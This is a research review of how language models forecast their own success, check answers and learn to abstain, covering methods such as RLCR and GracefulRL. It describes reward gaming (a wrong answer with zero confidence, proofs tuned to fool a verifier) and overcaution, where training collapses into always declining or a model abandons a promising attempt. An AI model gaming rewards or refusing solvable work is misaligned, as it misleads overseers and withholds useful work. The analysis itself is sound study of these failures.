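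The best calibration so far comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the public plans of studies whose results appeared in 2026, and asked for an estimate of each effect and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained about 80% of the results and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. GPT-6 Astra's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

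A model's forecasts about its own proposed experiments are closer to self-assessment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing. After reading each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result and stated the probability of passing it. For comparison, a fresh copy of the same model made its own forecasts after seeing only the paper and the five proposals. Other agents then ran the experiments. The table gives Brier scores. It also gives the score a model would get by always stating its true pass rate, calculated from that rate.

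| Model | Experiments that passed | Always stating the pass rate | Proposing model | Fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

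All the models except GPT-6 Luna beat the constant forecast, although nobody could have known the pass rates in advance. The Claude models were underconfident and the other four were overconfident. GPT-6 Astra set stricter tests, often requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, so its low pass rate doesn't mean its ideas were bad. In one case, four proposals tested the same effect and all found support for it. The three that set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, and the one that set it at 8 failed.

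The models were worse at choosing among their proposals. Each model ranked its five experiments, and in 38% of cases its top choice was the one that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top choice was often the experiment the model had written down first, and Kanke found no evidence that the models' choices were better than always picking the first one written.

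### Judging answers that nobody knows

A model could also help with open problems by checking others' answers. *UQ*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), collects 500 questions, mostly scientific, that had gone unanswered for at least two years on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The researchers first tried various AI checks on Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key, to see which might work on the unanswered questions.

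OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of these exam questions correctly, but its verdicts on other models' answers were right 65% of the time. Nie and colleagues see this as evidence that checking is easier than answering, but the two figures aren't comparable because most of the answers being checked were wrong. In their main comparison, about 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time, and none of their checks did better.

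The shares of right and wrong answers that each check accepts are more informative. These are calculated from the published scores.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, simple question | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, three-stage check | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 40% |

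o3 could answer few of the questions itself, but it could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts were almost useless. The strictest check raised the share of right answers from 13% to 40%, but it discarded three quarters of the right ones. Models that were better at answering were not always better at checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than o3 at answering but worse at checking with a simple question.

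On the unsolved questions, the three-stage o3 check approved 144 answers. People managed to assess 91 of these and found 10 correct, or 11%, compared with 31% on the exam. A lower base rate of correct answers could explain the fall, as it could for Aletheia on the Erdős problems. If the check worked equally well on both sets, about 4% of the models' answers to the unsolved questions were right. The check may also have worked less well on the unsolved questions, since it often missed references to works that don't exist.

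With simple questions, Gemini overrated its own answers most, the OpenAI models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage check removed most of this bias. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. This seems to be because whatever made an error convincing when the model wrote it can make it convincing again when the model checks it.

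Bansal and colleagues found no such favouritism in predictions about machine-learning ideas, where models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own. But half of those ideas were meant to lower the score, so a model had no particular reason to predict better results for them.

### What later outcomes leave out

Waiting for results takes time, so experimenters often ask models to predict outcomes that are already known, as if from a past date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that information from after that date can reach the model through searches or training. Experimenters can restrict the searches but can't remove what the model has learned, so the questions must date from after its training.

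This leaves fewer and fewer papers to test each new model on. Vivalt had 36 usable papers from 2026, but only 21 were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra. She turned off web access, excluded studies with earlier public findings and had the models flag any results they remembered. The models flagged none in the papers she kept. A few leaked papers would also change her accuracy figures little, because most of the error comes from a handful of badly predicted papers.

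Selection is harder to deal with. Models wrote 14,103 questions for Vivalt's study from the study plans, but the main analysis used only 1,459, mostly because the others had no clear match among the published results. If economists are more likely to leave out messy or puzzling outcomes, the published ones are easier to predict. The study also covers only trials that produced a public paper.

The problem is probably worse for AI methods, because a published paper usually presents a new method that worked. Ideas that failed early don't appear in the test. That may be one reason Wen and colleagues' system scored 77% on published pairs but 64% on unpublished ones, although the second set is too small to be sure.

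Other studies score research judgement without testing which ideas work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models reached 26% of the human level when scored by the papers they cited and 18% when scored by the ideas themselves. A good proposal that nobody took up would count as a miss, so the test partly measures conformity. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. But in the study of AI methods, the specialists did no better than chance at predicting which idea would win, so experts' preference for an idea may be a poor sign that it will succeed.

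The obvious remedy is to try every idea, including those the model rates lowest. Kanke could do this because half of the experiments took 12 minutes or less to implement. It takes much longer in larger projects. For the 33 unpublished pairs, researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each new idea.

### Does forecasting skill imply self-knowledge?

A model's knowledge of biology or economics could help it predict experiments well even if it cannot predict which problems it can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities for biological hypotheses were too low, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for its own proofs were too high by 51 percentage points. The tasks differ in many ways, and Sol Ultra had picked the conjectures itself. Still, raising Sol Ultra's forecasts to correct for Sol's underconfidence in biology would have made them worse.

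If models had special knowledge of themselves, they should predict their own results better than an equally informed outsider. Kanke's comparison found no clear advantage. The proposing models' average Brier score was only 0.006 better than that of the fresh copies, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The test may have given the proposing models little chance to show an advantage, because each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, which left the proposing model with little private information. Other agents also ran the experiments, so the forecasts did not depend on what the proposing model could do.

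*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests the point more directly with factual questions. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. This might have been because Qwen could answer more of the questions itself, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the answers. They again found little sign that either model had an advantage in judging its own answers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which covers 20 models and six benchmarks, reaches a similar conclusion.

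A mathematician who wants a forecast therefore has little reason to ask only the model that will do the work. In Kanke's study, the average of six models' probabilities had a better Brier score (0.179) than the probabilities from the models that had proposed the experiments (0.192).

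## Do calibration and abstention methods carry over to research?

Researchers can make a model's self-assessments more trustworthy by correcting its confidence afterwards, or by training it to state calibrated probabilities and to decline when it would probably fail. They developed almost all of these methods on questions with known answers, and each method depends on something that open problems may not provide.

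### What the confidence methods need

To measure agreement among repeated answers, a program has to tell which answers match. This is easy when the answers are dates. But 16 attempts to prove the same conjecture all end in the same claim, so their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. Comparing the arguments is also unreliable, because two valid proofs may look nothing alike and two invalid ones may rest on the same false lemma. Agreement is more informative when an attempt can end in either a proof or a counterexample. If eight attempts claim a proof and eight claim a counterexample, at least eight are wrong.

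Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence for models that reason before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a calibration error of 0.36 when they used the probability of the final answer as the model's confidence. The model had usually committed to an answer while reasoning, so it gave that answer a probability near 1 whether or not it was right.

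A mathematician can ask a model for a numerical forecast on any problem, including an open conjecture, but the forecast may be far off, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's were. To correct such forecasts, the mathematician needs similar past problems with known outcomes.

Probes, which are simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right, also need labelled cases. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models. Probes trained on some factual questions also worked on others, and the same was true within logic and, to a lesser extent, mathematics. Transfer between these domains was much worse and showed no stable pattern. Even within mathematics, AUROC was only 0.63 before the model answered and 0.67 after. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies don't give for their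 strongest models.

Conformal methods, which set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, assume that new problems come from the same source as the labelled ones used to set it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on ARC, a collection of school science questions, should have kept wrong answers below 20%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, every model exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise offers no guarantee for a correction fitted to one set of trivia questions and used on another.

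Having too few labelled cases can be a problem even when the source stays the same. In *Certified by Abstention* (2026), small models solved school arithmetic problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems for each model. A threshold could be certified at a 5% error rate only if at least 104 solutions scored above it, all of them correct. The methods accepted fewer than 0.1% of the solutions. Few areas of research could produce 104 graded results from one model before its successor came out.

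A guarantee can also hold but be of little use. Suppose the mathematician applies the conformal rule to the 87 forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues scored, counts each failed attempt as an error and tolerates an error rate of 10%. At most seven failed attempts may then pass her threshold. A threshold of 0.80 is acceptable, since nine attempts pass it and six of those failed. The guarantee limits failures as a share of all the problems, so it can hold even when two thirds of the attempts that pass are failures.

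### Why rescaling breaks when the base rate changes

Rescaling works well on the set of problems used to fit it. If the mathematician replaces each of the 87 forecasts with the success rate in its band, the Brier score falls from 0.351 to 0.083. This slightly overstates the gain, because the same outcomes are used to fit and test the correction. Most of the gain comes from lowering the average forecast, since forecasting the 10% base rate for every problem scores 0.093.

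The trouble starts with a new set of problems. Let π be the model's base rate on a set and s its forecast for one problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success given that forecast are

odds(success | s) = π/(1 − π) × P(s | success)/P(s | failure)

The second factor measures how much more often the model gives this forecast to problems it will solve than to problems it won't. Even if this factor stays the same on the new set, so that the forecasts separate successes from failures as well as before, the first factor changes with the base rate, and so does the correct probability.

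On the geometry problems, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 3 of the 8 conjectures with forecasts from 0.80 to 0.89, and 2 of the 42 with forecasts from 0.50 to 0.59. The table shows what those forecasts would mean on problem sets with other base rates. Two of those base rates, 3% and 30%, are close to the rates at which other models solved the problems in FrontierMath Erdős and in Adamczewski's OEIS Open.

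| Base rate | Correct probability for a forecast in the 0.50s | Correct probability for a forecast in the 0.80s |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 14% |
| 10% (geometry problems) | 5% | 38% |
| 30% | 16% | 69% |

A correction fitted to the geometry problems would turn a forecast in the 0.80s into 38% on every set of problems. If the mathematician knew the new base rate, she could multiply the odds by the right amount, but she has to estimate that rate from attempts on the new problems. Two successes in 20 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%, which covers every base rate in the table. The base rate also depends on the budget for each attempt, so it can change even when the problems stay the same.

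*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* shows that one correction shared by several models helps little. The correction is a temperature, a number that divides the log-odds of every stated probability. A temperature greater than 1 pulls the probabilities towards 50%. The average calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task. Temperatures are also limited on hard problems because they can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. All of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were at least 50%, so no temperature could have brought their average near 10%. Platt scaling can move probabilities across 50% because it also shifts the log-odds.

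Platt scaling and temperature scaling don't change the ranking of the forecasts or the AUROC, because each applies a single increasing function to all of them. Using a separate function for each group can change how forecasts in different groups rank against each other, for instance by lowering the forecasts for famous conjectures more than those for obscure ones. But the new information comes from whoever chose the groups, and the order within each group stays the same.

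Results on TruthfulQA show the limit of rescaling. For Gemma3-12B, it nearly corrected the threshold taken from ARC, cutting the excess of wrong answers from 12.6 points to 0.9. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess stayed near 30 points because the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training can in principle change the ranking as well. Developers of reasoning models commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as grading by accuracy does.

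Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the reward for correctness:

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

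The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The average reward is therefore highest, at p², when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while a stated confidence of 1 gives 0.40. Since p² grows with p, the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the correctness term, the reward would be −(q − y)², and a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The choice of squared error also matters. Log loss, another standard score, rewards honesty about a given answer too, but its penalty has no upper limit. Replacing the squared error with log loss would give an honest model an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong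 answer with a confidence of 0 would earn exactly 0, so the reward would favour such answers on hard research problems, where p is usually low.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary method of training for correctness.

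| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the kind of problem used in training (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA). The improvement in AUROC is more interesting because rescaling could not have produced it. Some of that improvement carried over to new kinds of question, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on the other sets. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often still high outside the training domain. They also removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, which may have made self-assessment easier.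 A model can learn to look for a missing paragraph, a cue that open conjectures don't provide.

A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On the other datasets, its calibration error was 0.24 and its AUROC was only 0.58. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

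### Rewarding a model for declining

A model can also learn to decline without stating a probability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced GracefulRL, which divides attempts into successes, errors and fallbacks. A fallback is a safe alternative to finishing the task, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns c, a value between 0 and 1 that acts as the threshold in the earlier threshold rule.

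Standard policy-gradient methods often fail with these rewards. They sample several responses to a problem and make those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward for declining, c, is 0.4 and the model currently solves 10% of the problems it tries. Trying earns only 0.1 on average, so training pushes the model towards declining. Once it declines 99% of the time, a batch of 32 samples usually contains no attempts. Every sample then earns 0.4, none is above average, and the model stops learning, even though it might have become able to solve many of these problems with more practice.

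The mathematics shows the same thing. If a success earns 1, a fallback earns c and an error earns 0, the average reward is S + cF, where S and F are the probabilities of success and fallback on a problem. Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises this average fastest. The part of the gradient that favours successes is proportional to S, so it almost disappears when successes are rare. Arora and colleagues prove that the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty. In a maze where the agent could walk to a safe square instead of the goal, two standard methods trained it within a few steps to always choose the safe square. With one of them, this happened at every tested fallback reward of 0.3 or more. At 0.1 the agent never learned to use the safe square.

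GracefulRL instead maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

A logarithm responds to proportional changes. If S doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 because successes replace fallbacks, and c is 0.4, the average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new objective rises by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. In the gradient, the logarithm divides by S, which cancels the factor that had made rare successes contribute almost nothing. Training therefore still strongly rewards finding successes, even when the model declines almost everything. The second term penalises errors and treats success and fallback alike.

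The logarithms also change the best policy. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability p below c. Under the plain rewards, the model should never attempt it. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives an attempt rate of (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, the model should still attempt the problem 22% of the time. This provides more attempts to learn from, but it also means that the best policy includes some guessing.

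### What GracefulRL achieved

Arora and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on competition mathematics. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. A sentence after each problem specified the level, from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "be quite careful and avoid guessing" (c = 0.8).

On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, moving from the boldest to the most cautious setting cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model therefore solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting and at most 17.8% at the most cautious one, where it must have declined at least 73%. At most about two thirds of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were right, compared with at most about one fifth at the boldest.

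That is a large improvement for anyone who has to check the answers, but the accuracy is still below what the reward was designed to produce. A model that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds 80% should be right more than 80% of the time. With c at 0.8, the cautious model scored at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have scored by declining everything. On the training problems at c = 0.4, the smaller model solved 21% and declined 58%, for a score of 0.44. Ordinary policy gradients produced a model that always declined, which scores 0.40. That model was useless, but its reward was only slightly lower, which helps explain why ordinary training can settle on always declining.

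Arora and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and had them decline to answer whenever their stated confidence was below a threshold. GracefulRL solved more problems than these models at the same error rate. In the larger RLCR model, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the Brier score continued to improve. The form of the reward may partly explain this. When a model's chance of solving a hard problem rises from 10% to 20%, its average reward under RLCR rises by only 0.03 if it reports its confidence honestly, compared with 0.10 under ordinary training, so RLCR gives it little incentive to improve on hard problems.

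The mathematics model's F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. An ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.59. But about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score roughly 0.6. Most of the rise could therefore come from the model abstaining more often on all questions. AbstentionBench also treats every answerable question as one the model should answer, even if it is too hard for that model, so it doesn't measure exactly what GracefulRL trains models to do.

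The test most like a long task was the game Minesweeper, which requires a series of irreversible decisions. Success meant clearing the board, an error usually meant hitting a mine, and a fallback meant surviving until the turns ran out. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with c, the reward for surviving, at 0.5 cleared 77.4% of the boards and made errors on 6.0%. With no reward for surviving, it cleared 67.4% and made errors on 17.0%. The more cautious model won more often, perhaps because avoiding risky moves kept it in positions it could still win. The researchers didn't test coding agents or long projects because they lacked the computing power.

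### Learning when to hand over a problem

GracefulRL's models usually decline after working on a problem for a while. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to decide, before starting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger model. They first let each model try every training problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. They then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched these labels.

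The score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the two decisions. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B rose from 0.51 to 0.80 and kept all its problem-solving ability. Fine-tuning the same model to output the correct label directly left it with only 13% of that ability, so the label no longer described the model that was using it. (They retested each model after training for this reason.)

Only part of this improvement appears to reflect self-knowledge. When Yang and colleagues shuffled decisions among problems from the same benchmark, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points, so much of the improvement came from telling school arithmetic from competition problems. But part of it was specific to the model. On 722 coding problems, a Qwen model's decisions still followed its own success rates after controlling for those of another model, OLMoE. The partial correlations were 0.22 to 0.32, compared with 0.04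 to 0.09 for OLMoE's success rates after controlling for Qwen's. Models without this training have shown little sign of such private knowledge, so training may be able to create some. However, one other model's success rate is only a rough measure of general difficulty.

The skill carried over unevenly to new subjects. Training on mathematics or science raised the coding score from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. But on science questions, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

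Declining to answer is more useful if the response also identifies what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model graded its explanation of the problem, such as an undefined variable, as correct. On their main test, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 9% to 68%, and it gave the right reason for 55%.

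This would help with flawed statements such as L2 and L30, where a missing condition made a conjecture easy to refute, but it doesn't teach a model to recognise problems beyond its ability. On answerable questions, the model scored 0 for a wrong answer and lost a point for declining, so the reward encouraged it to guess on hard ones.

### Does the habit last without a verifier?

All the methods train a model with feedback from a verifier, which can be a program that compares answers, a game, or a judging model with a reference explanation. These methods could help with research if a model that learns when to decline on checkable problems also declines appropriately on problems nobody can check. Training on one subject often helped on another, which gives some support for this. But researchers need to know the answers to score a transfer test, so the tests cover only new subjects with answer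 keys. The models were also small, and nearly all the tasks were short questions. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method transfers to open-ended work.

Larger developers have begun to train models to abstain, but apparently they too do so only where answers are known. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards that teach a model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. The model can learn to abstain from a question only if its sampled replies include both abstentions and wrong answers, and it can learn to answer only if they include both abstentions and correct answers. On an open problem without a verifier, the training program can't separate correct answers from wrong ones, so it can't teach the model when to answer and when to abstain.

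A learned verifier can replace the answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model writes proofs and learns to find and repair faults in them before submitting them to another model for judging. A second check removes reported faults that aren't in the proof. The method did well on competition mathematics, and its developers hope it will eventually extend to research.

The model risks learning to predict whether the verifier will accept a proof rather than whether the proof is correct. In the earlier base-rate example, a verifier accepted 21% of a model's proofs although only 2% were correct. With that verifier, RLCR would train the model to state 21% confidence, making it perfectly calibrated against the verifier but about ten times too confident that its proofs are correct. Further training could widen the gap, because a proof with a well-hidden flaw earns the same reward as a correct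 one.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Lean can check a proof of a conjecture that nobody has proved before, and the conjectures in OEIS Open are already written in Lean. Researchers could use RLCR or GracefulRL on them directly, counting an attempt as a success if Lean accepted a proof within the budget. Adamczewski notes that most of these conjectures have probably received little attention and that their mathematical significance is uncertain, so training on them wouldn't show how well the habit carries over to harder questions or to research that nobody can formalise.

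Researchers could also test a model's forecasts on parts of a problem, such as individual lemmas. This would quickly produce many labelled cases from the same area of research as the main conjecture. However, the base rate of success would be different, because people and models tend to isolate the steps they know how to do. If nine of a proof's ten steps are routine, good forecasts for those nine are little evidence that the forecast for the tenth is good.

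Expert grading is the most direct substitute, but also the scarcest. The second round of First Proof needed two or three specialists to grade each of 39 answers. Even if all 39 had been right, they would have been too few for the 5% guarantee in *Certified by Abstention*. Grades from one round can help correct forecasts in the next only if the models and problems stay similar, and the leading systems had changed by the third round.

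Problems with withheld answers, like those in First Proof or the shadow evaluations, resemble research more closely than exam questions do. But somebody has already solved each of them, so they are easier on average than problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A model that learns from them to predict a 70% success rate will be overconfident on open problems, although its ranking of problems by likely success may carry over better than its probabilities. Each problem also becomes much less useful as a test once its answer is public.

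### The cost of too much caution

A model can avoid errors by refusing everything difficult. Liang and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty for declining answerable questions. The model then declined 82% of the unanswerable questions, up from 68%, but also 36% of the answerable ones, up from 20%, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57% to 46%. Even with the penalty, the model was less accurate on answerable questions than a version trained without any unanswerable ones, which got 67.5% right.

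Abstaining does less harm when a model can pass the problems it declines to a stronger one. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy on mathematics rose from 69% to 80% when the problems it declined were sent to a much larger model. For an open conjecture, there may be no more capable model or person to ask, so a declined problem stays unsolved.

Many research problems are worth attempting despite a low chance of success. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 OEIS conjectures with a budget of $50 per attempt, so each resolved conjecture cost at most about $170 on average. If it had estimated a 30% chance for every conjecture, matching its overall success rate, and had been told to decline anything below 50%, it would have resolved none of them. But if a resolved conjecture is worth $1,000 to the mathematician and Lean checks the proof, a $50 attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 5%.

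The threshold for showing her an unchecked proof is different, because she has to check it herself. Suppose checking takes a week whether or not the proof is right. If a correct proof is worth ten weeks of her time, she should want to see any proof with more than a 10% chance of being right. A threshold of 80%, like GracefulRL's most cautious setting, makes sense only if a correct proof is worth at most 1.25 weeks. The threshold rises if she has more proofs to read than time to check them. A stated probability lets her decide which proofs to check, which she can't do if the model's only output is "I don't know".

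Declining can also end an attempt that was going well. In one example from Arora and colleagues, a model had to find how many marbles an urn could contain. It reached an equation in which two whole numbers multiplied to 5/3, recognised that this was impossible and concluded that it had probably made a mistake. It had in fact multiplied two quantities that it should have compared. Finding this mistake would have put it back on the way to the answer, but it cited "the time invested" and declined.
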